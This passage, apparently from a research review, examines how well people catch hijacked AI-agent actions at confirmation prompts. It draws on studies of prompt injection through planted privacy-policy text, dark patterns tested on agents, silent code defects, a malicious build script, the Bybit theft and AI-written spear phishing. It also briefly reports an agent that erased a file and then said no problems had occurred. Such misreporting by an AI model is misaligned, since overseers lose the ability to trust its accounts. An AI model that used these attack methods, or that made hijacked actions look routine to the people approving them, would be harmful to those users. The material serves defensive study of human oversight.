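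Participants who saw one of the stronger warnings (the reminder or the alert) and still missed the attack often came away trusting agents more, although the paper argues that encountering an attack teaches people caution. One IT professional who missed the attack said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People apparently took the warnings as a sign that somebody was looking after security, which is a reasonable inference in most software.

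### Fine print and out-of-place questions

Chen and colleagues tested what people overlook when they do the tasks themselves. Their 39 participants, all in the United States, each did six tasks, one for each kind of manipulation. They worked on altered copies of real pages from airlines, health services, government offices and other sites. They used an invented person's details and were told to avoid privacy violations.

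In the manipulation that gives the paper its title, a privacy policy popped up before the end of the task. Its text contained malicious instructions and a false justification for collecting data that the task didn't need. All but one of the 39 participants accepted the policy, and 35 went on to enter sensitive information that was out of place. Chen and colleagues gave the same pages to six agents, including Operator:

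| Manipulation that succeeded (of 39) | People | Agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a privacy policy | 35 | 29 | 7 |
| Form field for irrelevant private data | 29 | 30 | 3 |
| Link to a phishing page | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Paid subscription switched on in advance | 30 | 34 | 29 |
| Emotional appeal to add a subscription | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Link that freezes the page | 4 | 7 | 0 |

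The first row measures failure slightly differently for agents and people. An agent failed if it carried out the instructions in the policy, while a person failed by agreeing to the policy and then supplying the data. Operator's numbers were low, but it stopped so often that it finished only between a quarter and a half of the tasks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not reliably prevent these failures, but nobody in their experiment was overseeing an agent. Still, 38 people accepted a policy they had probably not read, which suggests that a user won't find the planted text behind an agent's odd behavior. But the user can refuse the behavior without finding the text. If an agent follows such a policy and commits a local violation, such as asking to enter a health insurance number on a flight booking page, the user can see that the number doesn't belong there.

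The second row of the table is therefore more worrying for confirmation prompts. These pages had no long text to skip, and the extra field asking for irrelevant data was in plain sight. For example, a page for looking up a flight asked for a credit score just below the confirmation code. Of 39 people, 29 filled in a field of this kind.

The artificial setting surely contributed. The credit score belonged to an invented person whose details the researchers had supplied, and they had deliberately left open which details to enter. Participants could reasonably have thought they were meant to complete every field. People would likely be more careful with their own credit score, so three quarters is best read as a high estimate.

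The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many people left the preselected subscription on. The 76.9% cited above comes from its results table, but the figure in its text is 35.9%, which the paper uses to argue that people are more cautious than agents about default settings. If the table is right, people did no better than Operator.

### Watching the agent instead of the page

Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* watched the agent Operator do eight tasks and did another eight by themselves. The paper reports that in 14 of 16 designs, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when overseeing the agent than when working alone. But four of those 14 were ties in which everyone avoided the manipulation both ways, so overseers did better on ten designs and worse on two.

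Much of the improvement may be due to Operator. When the researchers had tested the agent alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations without help and stopped to ask the user at the other five. If the recordings followed the same course, those five are the designs where the outcome depended on the person:

| Share who avoided the manipulation | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
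| Preselected option that harms the user | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Demand for personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important terms placed where few people look | 20% | 33% |
| Account creation presented as compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Across these five designs, participants avoided an average of 54% of the manipulations when overseeing and 33% when working alone. The individual percentages are rough, but the average is a more cautious estimate of how well oversight worked than the near-perfect scores on the other designs.

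The study attributes the improvement to a cautious habit. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This let them avoid the manipulation without identifying it. All 16 websites contained manipulation, so the study can't show how often the same habit would have led participants to end a harmless task.

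When asked after each task whether they had noticed manipulative design, participants answered "No" 66% of the time if they had overseen an agent and 59% if they had done the task themselves. The gap is about a dozen answers out of 176 in each condition, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the interviews support it. Several participants had looked only at the product the agent picked or the one tab it opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

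Understanding the agent also took effort. The screen showed the agent's plan and actions in separate panels, and eight participants said they switched between them and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants almost always looked at the action and then almost always confirmed it.

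### Checks that miss the problem

People who miss a problem have often checked something else. Dissanayake and colleagues could trace this closely because they had planted the agent's errors themselves. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each did six short programming tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the checks but was wrong. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

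In one task, the agent wrote code to add up what gym members owed, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more checking than required, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks they examined a specific risk, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks, but in the other five they had the evidence on the screen and didn't understand what it meant.

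These were ordinary errors in finished code, and finding them takes different skills from judging whether an agent should send a file. The way the checks failed applies better to confirmation prompts than the 39% figure does. In the invoice example, a conscientious user might check the recipient, find nothing wrong, and feel that they have checked the request well enough.

The detection rate also varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. An average over six such tasks, or over the nine attacks in *Are You Sure?*, depends mostly on which ones the researchers chose.

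Participants did better once they became suspicious, at least for a while. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, and the increase remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. One participant said a failure had made them think there might be "a trap in the questions". The 28% is therefore the better guide to how people perform when they have no particular reason to be suspicious.

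A visible failure seemed to have a similar but short-lived effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after code that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If a single success makes people relax, very little of this alertness would last in normal use, where most of what an agent does is fine. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

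### Does confidence help?

Before they started, 75% of the participants in *Are You Sure?* felt confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's output. The paper compares this with the overconfidence found in studies of people judging phishing emails. Confidence didn't help participants notice attacks. The more confident participants noticed 8.0% of them, and the less confident noticed 8.9%. People who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than people who said they didn't.

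Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence after each task, when they had the actual code in front of them, but these ratings were hardly more informative. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed. The average rating was still 4.1 on the task that only one person in 12 got right.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. Their average rating was 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for defects they missed. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed. So people have some idea of when they have looked harder than usual, but they couldn't judge whether they had looked hard enough. They also spent longer on the defects they found, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though part of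 that time went into repairs.

*Are You Sure?* reports two strong predictors of noticing an attack. Participants who found the agent's work inconsistent with their expectations noticed 24% of attacks, compared with 7% for everyone else, and the figures for people who distrusted the output during the task are almost the same. The paper treats these as ways of thinking that protect people, but participants gave both ratings after the task, so noticing the attack may have caused the ratings rather than the other way round. Someone who has just spotted "Universität" in a cover letter will naturally say that the letter was not what they expected. Results for general trust in AI, which participants rated before they began, are mixed. People who noticed an attack started with slightly lower trust on average, but another analysis in the paper finds no difference between high-trust and low-trust participants.

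### Are technical experts worse at this?

The most surprising claim in *Are You Sure?* is that IT professionals noticed fewer attacks than other people, which the paper calls the "Expert's Paradox". Its explanation is that experts judge the quality of what the agent produces and take the process behind it on trust. The direction is the same at all three levels of warning:

| Attacks noticed | IT professionals | Other participants |
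|---|---|---|
| Single notice | 6.8% (69 people) | 9.6% (114 people) |
| Reminder | 18.4% (29 people) | 21.5% (31 people) |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% (21 people) | 26.5% (39 people) |

These differences are small, and the paper gives no significance test for them. In the largest comparison, the percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for the professionals and 33 of 342 for the others. If the two groups were equally good at noticing attacks, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four. That calculation treats each person's three answers as independent, which makes the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is.

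The two groups also probably did different tasks. One of the three task sets contained both coding tasks and the medical one, and the researchers gave it to people with relevant backgrounds. If attacks in that set were harder to see, that alone would lower the professionals' score.

Comparisons within a single task avoid this problem but leave even fewer people to compare. When the agent recommended a malicious software package with a misleading name, none of the professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. When the task was to assess a candidate's code, 9.1% of the professionals and 13.5% of the others noticed something. The percentages for the others would fit a group of 37, which would mean three people noticed in the first task and five in the second.

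The evidence for a difference by education is somewhat firmer. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance according to the paper's test. Age may explain part of the difference, since participants aged 35 and over also noticed fewer attacks than younger ones.

Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite for programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is statistically significant, if narrowly. People who regularly handed long tasks to an AI agent caught no more defects than people who rarely did.

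The two results are compatible if skill helps mainly when the fault is in the work itself. A good programmer can see from the code that refunds are missing. The same programmer may know how to install a package but not check whether the name the agent recommends is the real package's.

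## Can a person see the hijack in a prompt that looks routine?

A programmer who checks a package name can catch the attack only if the wrong name is on the screen and the right one is there to compare it with. Detection therefore depends first on what users can see, and then on how attentive they are. A hijacked action can look routine in three ways.

First, a wrong detail may be visible but easy to miss. For example, an agent may ask to pay the right supplier the right amount, but with a few digits of the account number changed. The user can spot the change if they have the correct number to compare it with.

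Second, the action may be wrong only because of earlier steps, like the transfer of report.csv in the invoice example.

Third, the displayed text may be accurate and still not reveal what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, the usual command for building a Rust program. A malicious outside package in the project has a build script that reads the user's private login key and changes the command-line settings. The prompt shows only `cargo build`. A complete log of the agent's earlier steps would show the raw rows in report.csv but not this script, which hasn't run yet.

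Users may find out about such an effect only afterwards. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and uninformative prompts were a recurring problem in them. Among the reports that made clear whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% of users had noticed it immediately, 10% noticed it later, and 8% hadn't noticed it at all, typically because the agent had silently leaked login credentials. People mostly report harm they have noticed, so the true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher. Asking the agent doesn't necessarily help. In one report, an agent that had just erased a file said that no problems had occurred.

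### When both requests produce the same screen

Suppose the prompt reads "send report.csv to the auditor" whether the file holds totals or raw rows. A user who has only that line to go on has the same information both times. Whatever makes the user refuse applies equally to the legitimate file and the hijacked one. For requests like this,

detection rate = false refusal rate

and the sensitivity, d′, is zero.

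The same reasoning covers a mixture of different prompts. Let r(s) be the probability that a user refuses on seeing screen s. Then, adding up over all possible screens,

detection rate = Σ r(s) × P(s | hijacked)

false refusal rate = Σ r(s) × P(s | legitimate)

where P(s | hijacked) is the share of hijacked actions that produce screen s, and P(s | legitimate) is the same share for legitimate actions. If every screen is equally common in both groups, the two sums are equal no matter what r is. A user who becomes more suspicious changes r, which moves both rates together.

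Participants in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues refused about 8% of legitimate requests when shown the conventional prompt. At that rate, a user who faces 100 hijacked requests that look exactly like legitimate ones will refuse about 8 and approve the rest. To catch 50, the user would also have to refuse half of the legitimate requests that look the same, and few people would keep using an agent if they had to refuse that many.

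The 45% detection rate in that study doesn't contradict the limit, because the hijacked and legitimate requests didn't all look the same.

The 8% is also an average over legitimate requests of every kind. People probably refuse the most routine ones less often. If they refuse only 2% of requests to run `cargo build`, they will catch only 2% of the malicious builds.

### What memory can add

The user may know things that aren't on the screen, most importantly what they asked for. Suppose that in a share m of hijacked requests, the user knows something that rules the action out, and always refuses. If the user treats the rest like any other request,

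detection rate = m + (1 − m) × false refusal rate

With a false refusal rate of 8%, the detection rate is about 17% if m is 10%, 36% if m is 30%, and 54% if m is 50%. These figures slightly overstate how much memory helps, because a user who has forgotten asking for an email will refuse a legitimate one.

Remembering the task helps users catch a hijack only if they can see something that conflicts with it. A user who only asked the agent to reconcile invoices can refuse a request to send email if they remember the task. But the user in the invoice example did ask for an email to the auditor, so they expect the prompt. Even if they remember the instruction "summary totals only", it doesn't help until they look inside report.csv. An attack is therefore especially hard to catch when it takes over a step the user is already waiting for.

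A hijacked agent may write misleading text into the confirmation prompt, so its description of an action is weak evidence that the action is harmless.

None of this limits a user's ability to spot a wrong detail that the prompt plainly shows. A careful user with the right account number could refuse every altered payment and approve every unaltered one. Online banking provides some of the most direct evidence of how close people come to that in practice.

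### Account numbers in text messages

Banks have to assume that an attacker may control the customer's computer. Malicious software in the browser can change the account number of a transfer after the customer has typed it. Some banks therefore text the customer a one-time code and the transfer details the bank received. The customer checks that the details are correct, then types the code into the bank's website. The message arrives over the phone network, so it contains the altered number even if the computer still displays the original.

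The protection depends entirely on that comparison, because the code works whether or not the customer has read the number next to it. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, investigated this kind of confirmation. The same group gives the results of its experiment in a later paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Josang, 2010). When half the digits of the recipient's account number were different, 21% of the attacks succeeded. When only one digit out of eight was different, 61% succeeded. The detection rates were therefore 79% and 39%. (The later paper also describes the 21% as a share of users, which is the same thing if each user faced one attack.)

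Partial checking would produce both results. Suppose people checked the number in 80% of transfers, but compared only four of its eight digits each time. When they checked, they would catch half of the one-digit changes and nearly all of the four-digit changes, or 40% and 79% overall. Other habits, such as looking mainly at the first and last digits, could fit the two results equally well. But the example shows how people can check most of their transfers and still miss most small changes.

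Alzomai and colleagues describe only the larger change as a realistic attack, presumably because a thief can rarely get an account number one digit away from the intended one. Attackers can choose email and web addresses more freely, so the 39% for the smaller change may be the better comparison for some confirmation prompts.

Neither figure comes with a false refusal rate, although participants would have had little reason to refuse a transfer whose number matched. The task also made the hijack about as easy to spot as it can be in a real confirmation. The bank's message contained the decisive detail, and participants could compare it with an exact number without having to make a judgment. Users rarely have all of these advantages when they review an agent's prompt.

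### Comparing with the wrong copy

People who compare the details can still compare them with the wrong source. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices by transfer. Each used the confirmation method they had with their bank. In the second transfer, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number. The web page that asked for the one-time code also showed the replacement, so it matched the transaction details the customer was supposed to verify. The correct number was on the invoice.

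Many participants checked the transfer against the page instead of the invoice, and a majority didn't check it at all. People who check nothing have little reason to refuse, so presumably fewer than half detected the hijack.

Participants who checked the number in the prompt against the page couldn't detect the attack, however carefully they compared the digits, because the two numbers matched just as they would in an honest transfer. The invoice was the only copy of the number that the attack hadn't changed.

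A user can easily make the mistake of checking the account number in a payment prompt by asking the agent for the supplier's number. Both numbers may come from the same planted text. A contract or an earlier payment that the user looks up separately is a much better source.

Haupert and Gabert also found that participants were less likely to fall for the attack if they had a technical background or experience with several confirmation methods. In *Are You Sure?*, IT professionals had no such advantage, perhaps because bank customers who understand why the bank uses a second device also know what to compare, while people reading an agent's output often had nothing to compare it with.

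Estimates of how many people skip the check altogether vary by study. *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, 2017), a summary of German research on fraud protection, reports that 28% used the bank's code without checking the amount or account number, well below the majority that Haupert and Gabert found.

Getting the confirmation to work can distract people from its content. TU Berlin (2017) compared text messages with a separate code generator that first has to receive the transaction data. This transfer often failed and took participants' full attention. Once it finally worked, they had "tunnel vision" and rushed to finish. They also rated the device harder to use than text messages on most scales. A user who has spent ten minutes getting an agent past an error may rush through the final prompt in the same way.

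### Signing requests in cryptocurrency wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet is a program that holds the secret keys to a person's digital assets. When a website tries to move assets or get permission to use them, the wallet shows the user a request to sign or reject. These requests resemble a coding agent's prompts more than a bank's text messages do, because they can contain function names, long hexadecimal addresses and blocks of structured data. Many also look routine, and users can't reverse a blockchain transaction.

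Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, showed six simulated requests to people who had used such wallets before. One group saw a copy of the standard screen of MetaMask, a widely used wallet. The other saw the same screen with an explanation in plain language and a colored risk label. The table shows the share of each group that signed:

| Request and its risk level | Standard screen | With explanation and label |
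|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace (low) | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible (low) | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organization (medium) | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens (medium) | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending of a token (high) | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request (high) | 32.7% | 17.7% |

With the standard screen, people refused about 65% of the high-risk requests, compared with 45% in the approval study, but they also refused about 40% of the low-risk ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.64, half the 1.26 that participants in the approval study reached with a conventional prompt. Confidence with the standard screen didn't distinguish the high-risk requests either. It averaged about 4 out of 5 for all six requests, including the two that people should have refused.

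The study's design probably explains many of the false refusals. Each scenario began with the confirmation screen, and the researchers had removed the branding. In real life, people who see a login request have usually just clicked "log in". These participants hadn't, so they couldn't judge whether a request was expected. They also lost nothing by refusing.

The second group did far better, refusing about 86% of the high-risk requests and 11% of the low-risk ones. However, their screen correctly labeled the high-risk requests in red, so much of the improvement may have come from following the labels.

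The paper reports 64 people per group, but the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and the statistical tests refer to 103 people. The text also reports that both groups were more than 85% accurate on low- and medium-risk requests, which contradicts the table. The percentages above come from the table.

An earlier test by Qin and Duan with 30 people allows a more precise comparison because it included both a regular spending permission and an unlimited one. Participants rated the unlimited permission as riskier, at 4.33 out of 5 on average compared with 2.93 for the regular one, but this hardly affected their decisions. Twelve of the 30 would have signed the unlimited permission, and 13 would have signed the regular one. If the regular permission counts as legitimate, the detection rate was 60% and the false refusal rate was 57%, which is barely better than if both requests had produced the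 same screen.

Wallet users also tend to check details that can look normal in a hijacked transaction. In a survey of 50 people, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few checked the more technical fields. Checking the amount and address is sensible for a payment, but it reveals little when the danger lies in a permission or a function call, or when the screen displays the right address for the wrong transaction.

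### The Bybit theft

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record involved a confirmation screen that looked routine. On February 21, 2025, attackers took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, including 401,347 ether, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The money was in a cold wallet, which is kept offline for safety. At least three people had to approve any transaction through a service called Safe{Wallet}, and the attackers had altered what the approvers saw.

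The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer from the cold wallet to one connected to the internet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. He said in a livestream two hours after the theft that every signer had seen the correct address on screen, according to the summary in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. But the transaction they signed changed the program controlling the wallet and gave the attackers control.

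The Bybit signers could have seen a false screen even if their own computers were secure. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports preliminary forensic findings that web archives held two copies of Safe's code from February 19, one clean and one malicious. Investigators had found no evidence of a breach in Bybit's systems. Safe said that the attackers had used a compromised machine to submit a disguised transaction, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, had instead suggested that the attackers compromised the signers' own devices.

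If an honest transfer would have produced the same screen, the equal-refusal limit applied to everyone who relied on that screen. Requiring several signatures doesn't remove the limit. Suppose each of three signers independently refuses 8% of transfers that look routine. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%, for honest and fraudulent transfers alike. Adding signers raises both rates equally unless at least one signer looks at different evidence.

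The signers may have had different evidence available on their hardware device, a separate gadget that stores the keys. According to an account in Communications of the ACM, they approved the transaction without verifying its full details there. They were like the bank customers who never looked at the invoice, although the signers' check may have been much harder. Qin and Duan note that wallets often show complex transactions as raw addresses and hexadecimal code. If the device did so here, a signer would have needed to know what a normal transfer looks like in that form to recognize that this one was different.

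We can't estimate a detection rate from the Bybit theft, because fraudulent transfers that signers refuse rarely make the news. The attacker also had more power than in the usual prompt injection, which changes what the agent does but not the approval software. Yet a developer who sees `cargo build` in a prompt can find an attack just as hard to detect as Bybit's signers did, even though the prompt is accurate. The malicious and harmless builds use the same command, and the developer probably asked for a build.

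## How accurately do people recognize phishing, and how far does the comparison carry?

Many hijacked actions leave some clue on the screen, though a malicious `cargo build` doesn't. Phishing research has far more data on how well people notice such clues. A phishing message imitates a legitimate one to get its recipient to click a malicious link, open an attachment or give away a password. In a test published in September 2026, people who had just finished a short training caught 75% of the phishing emails in a mixed set. In field experiments, where simulated phishing arrives unannounced, about 21% of recipients fall for it on average.

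The test's 25% miss rate comes from people who looked at every email, while the field figure covers everyone who received one, including people who never opened it. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, even though they seem to agree.

### When people are asked to judge

For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to help write office emails for an invented energy company. Each legitimate email, such as one about a payroll adjustment, had a phishing counterpart on the same subject. Thirty people recruited through Prolific clicked through nine typical signs of phishing, took a quiz, and then labeled every email as phishing or legitimate. Judging by the average session length, they spent at most about 23 seconds per email.

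They recognized 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. Those two rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. They also give the refusal threshold, which signal detection theory calls the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

The criterion is zero when people make both kinds of error equally often and positive when they lean toward approving. If flagging an email counts as a refusal, we can compare these results with two of the experiments on approval:

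| | Detection rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails (Winokur and colleagues) | 74.7% | 11.2% | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| Agent actions, conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Agent actions, ledger (Hossain and colleagues) | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| Wallet requests, standard screen (Qin and Duan) | 65% | 40% | 0.64 | −0.07 |

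People with the conventional prompt had a detection rate 30 percentage points lower than people judging emails, partly because they were more reluctant to refuse. If they had refused 11.2% of the legitimate requests, the same sensitivity would have given them a detection rate of about 52%. The rest of the gap arose because they were worse at telling attacks from legitimate requests, which is unsurprising given how little the conventional prompt showed them.

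The 75% is probably higher than people's everyday accuracy. Participants had studied the signs of phishing just before judging the emails, and almost half of the emails were phishing, neither of which is typical of everyday email use. Winokur and colleagues also removed 23 of their 169 candidate emails before the analysis, some because the sender and link looked plausible enough to contradict the intended label. Removing those emails makes sense when building a clean test set, but a real attacker would still send them.

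Detection rates also varied widely between emails. Participants caught 88% of phishing emails about surveys and prizes, 61% of those about data privacy and records, and only 42% of those about physical access and security. However, each of these subjects had only two to four phishing emails, and the effect of subject was not statistically significant overall. Still, a message about building access could plausibly look more routine than one about a prize.

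A single convincing fake can fool far more people than the average one. In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fraudulent. The most convincing fake copied a bank's site and replaced the "w" in its address with two v's. It fooled about 90% of the participants, even though they were looking for fakes. The sample was small, and browsers have changed a lot since then. But attackers can reuse whatever works best, so the worst result in a test may be a better guide to a determined attack than the average.

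### Recognizing a message and deciding what to do with it

People answering a confirmation prompt usually decide whether to proceed, which is slightly different from judging whether a request is malicious. *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) compared these two kinds of decision in two online experiments. Participants judged whether an email was phishing in a detection task and decided what to do with it in a behavior task. Canfield and colleagues calculated sensitivity and threshold separately for each task.

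Participants behaved cautiously but were still vulnerable because they had limited ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. Their performance also differed between judging an email and responding to it, while other changes to the task made little difference. This difference is a reason to be careful with the 75% from Winokur and colleagues, whose participants had to label each email. Answering "Do you want to proceed?" is closer to responding to an email than to judging one, and users may answer mainly based on whether the step seems useful.

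Participants who expected worse consequences were also less willing to treat an email as legitimate. An agent's user may worry about making a payment but not about attaching a file, even when attaching the file is what causes the harm.

### When nobody asks them to judge

The 21% comes from Sommestad and Karlzén's 2019 study, *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, which combined the results of 48 papers. Individual results vary widely around the mean. For example, employees at six healthcare organizations clicked on 14.2% of the nearly three million simulated phishing emails their employers sent between 2011 and 2018, according to an analysis described in NetSec.News' *Healthcare Employees Vulnerable to Phishing Attacks*.

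Failure rates in phishing tests depend heavily on the message an organization chooses. In a recent eight-month trial of phishing training among hospital staff, they ranged from 1.8% to 30% depending on the lure, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. Messages about supposed changes to vacation entitlements were among the most successful lures, according to heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*, and 56% of the staff clicked at least once during the study.

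That 56% is compatible with a low click rate per message. If people clicked on a random 8% of messages, about 57% of them (1 − 0.92¹⁰) would click at least once in ten messages. Similarly, a user who approves one in twelve hijacked actions would look careful in a single test, but would probably still approve one eventually if an attacker kept trying.

The 79% of recipients who did not fall for the phishing include some who never saw the message and others who read it but had no time to act on it, so fewer than 79% recognized it as phishing. If half of all recipients read a message and 21% of all recipients fall for it, 42% of the readers fall for it.

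Researchers who measure click rates also can't calculate a false refusal rate unless they send comparable legitimate messages. Suppose 21% of employees click the link in a fake notice from the personnel department. If 25% would click the link in a genuine notice, they barely distinguish the two. If 90% would, they distinguish them well. Without the false refusal rate, we can't calculate d′ for a field experiment.

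Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested the same 182 adults in the laboratory and at home. In the laboratory, participants rated 20 phishing and 20 safe emails for suspiciousness. At home, they received two simulated phishing emails a day for 30 days without knowing the emails were simulated. People who were better at telling the emails apart in the laboratory were less susceptible at home, but the correlation was only −0.21, so one score explains about 4% of the variance in the other.

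The scoring may partly explain this weak relationship. The home score only counted whether a person had ever opened a message, ever clicked a link and ever submitted information, so it ranged from zero to three. A finer score might have shown a stronger relationship. Even so, someone who does well in a phishing test may not do well with a busy inbox, and the same is probably true of tests of confirmation prompts.

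### How much confidence reveals

People are generally confident that they can spot phishing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 93% of 180 US workers said they were very or somewhat confident. The study didn't measure their accuracy, because every email was phishing and the participants knew it, so the result doesn't prove they were overconfident.

Winokur and colleagues could compare confidence with accuracy because their participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 80.1 for correct answers and 70.3 for wrong ones. The average over all answers was about 78, slightly below the 82% that participants got right. So participants weren't overconfident in general, although they were a little too confident about the phishing emails, where they were right only 75% of the time.

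The more serious problem is that confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong. The ratings had standard deviations of 22 and 24 points, so those for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A product that asked users to double-check only the decisions they felt unsure about would therefore miss many of the errors.

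Canfield and colleagues' results suggest one reason for this weak relationship. More confident participants had higher sensitivity, which should help them catch phishing, but they were also more willing to treat emails as legitimate, which lowers the detection rate. The two effects could largely cancel out, which would fit *Are You Sure?*, where confident and less confident participants noticed about the same share of attacks.

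### Phishing that fits the recipient's work

A fake invoice is more convincing to someone who pays invoices. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accounted for this in the Phish Scale, a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2020, *Categorizing human phishing difficulty*).

Raters using the scale first count the cues that could give the message away, such as spelling mistakes, a generic greeting or a mismatched link. A message with fewer cues is harder to detect. They then rate its premise alignment, which is how well its story fits the recipient's situation. A message scores higher on alignment if it imitates a workplace process, is relevant to the recipient's work, fits other current events, or makes the recipient worry about what will happen if they don't respond. It scores lower if recipients have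 already received training or warnings about that kind of message.

An email with few cues and high alignment is rated "very difficult" to recognize as phishing. High alignment can also partly make up for visible flaws, so a clumsy message may be moderately difficult to recognize for someone who was expecting something like it.

The ratings predict behavior reasonably well for groups. When researchers sent emails of different difficulty to about 12,000 people, click rates rose from 7.0% for the easiest to 15.0% for the hardest. But difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation between individuals, partly because most people didn't click on anything. The ratings combine cues with alignment, so we can't attribute the whole increase to how well the messages fitted people's work.

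The experiment by Francia and colleagues isolates the effect of fit a little better. Participants supplied their workplace, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails at four levels of personalization, from the workplace alone to all five details. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, so they roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. That is similar in size to the effect of difficulty on click rates.

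The survey was about phishing and measured stated intentions, so its rates are weak evidence of how people behave at work. Participants' explanations are more useful. Details that matched their role and routine made an email more believable, while vague or incorrect details made them suspicious, as did a request that came through the wrong channel. Adding details therefore helps an attacker only if the details are correct.

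Among people who didn't intend to click, better-tailored emails also led fewer to report the message as phishing and more to just delete it. Deleting it protects the recipient but doesn't alert the organization to the attack. Likewise, a user who refuses a hijacked action without recognizing that it was hijacked won't alert the organization.

### Phishing written by language models

Tailoring used to take an attacker time, and language models have made it cheap. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, built a tool that searched the web for information about each target and wrote a personal email. They sent emails to 101 people in four groups and recorded who clicked the link:

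| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, a measured rate of 54% could reflect a true rate of 35% or 73%, so the experiment can't show that AI is exactly as good as an expert. But the gap between generic and personal emails is too large to explain by chance.

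However, the 54% is not a reliable estimate of how many people would fall for such an email at work. The participants, mostly recruited around universities, had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so it was fairly reasonable to click on an interesting one. Because the people who received the generic emails had the same expectations, the comparison between groups is more informative than the rate in any one group.

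Other research has also found that personal context makes phishing more effective. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated phishing emails from people's public Instagram posts, and as few as ten posts per person were enough. Participants in their user study found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. They also cite an earlier experiment in which using the target's social network raised phishing's success rate from 16% to 72%.

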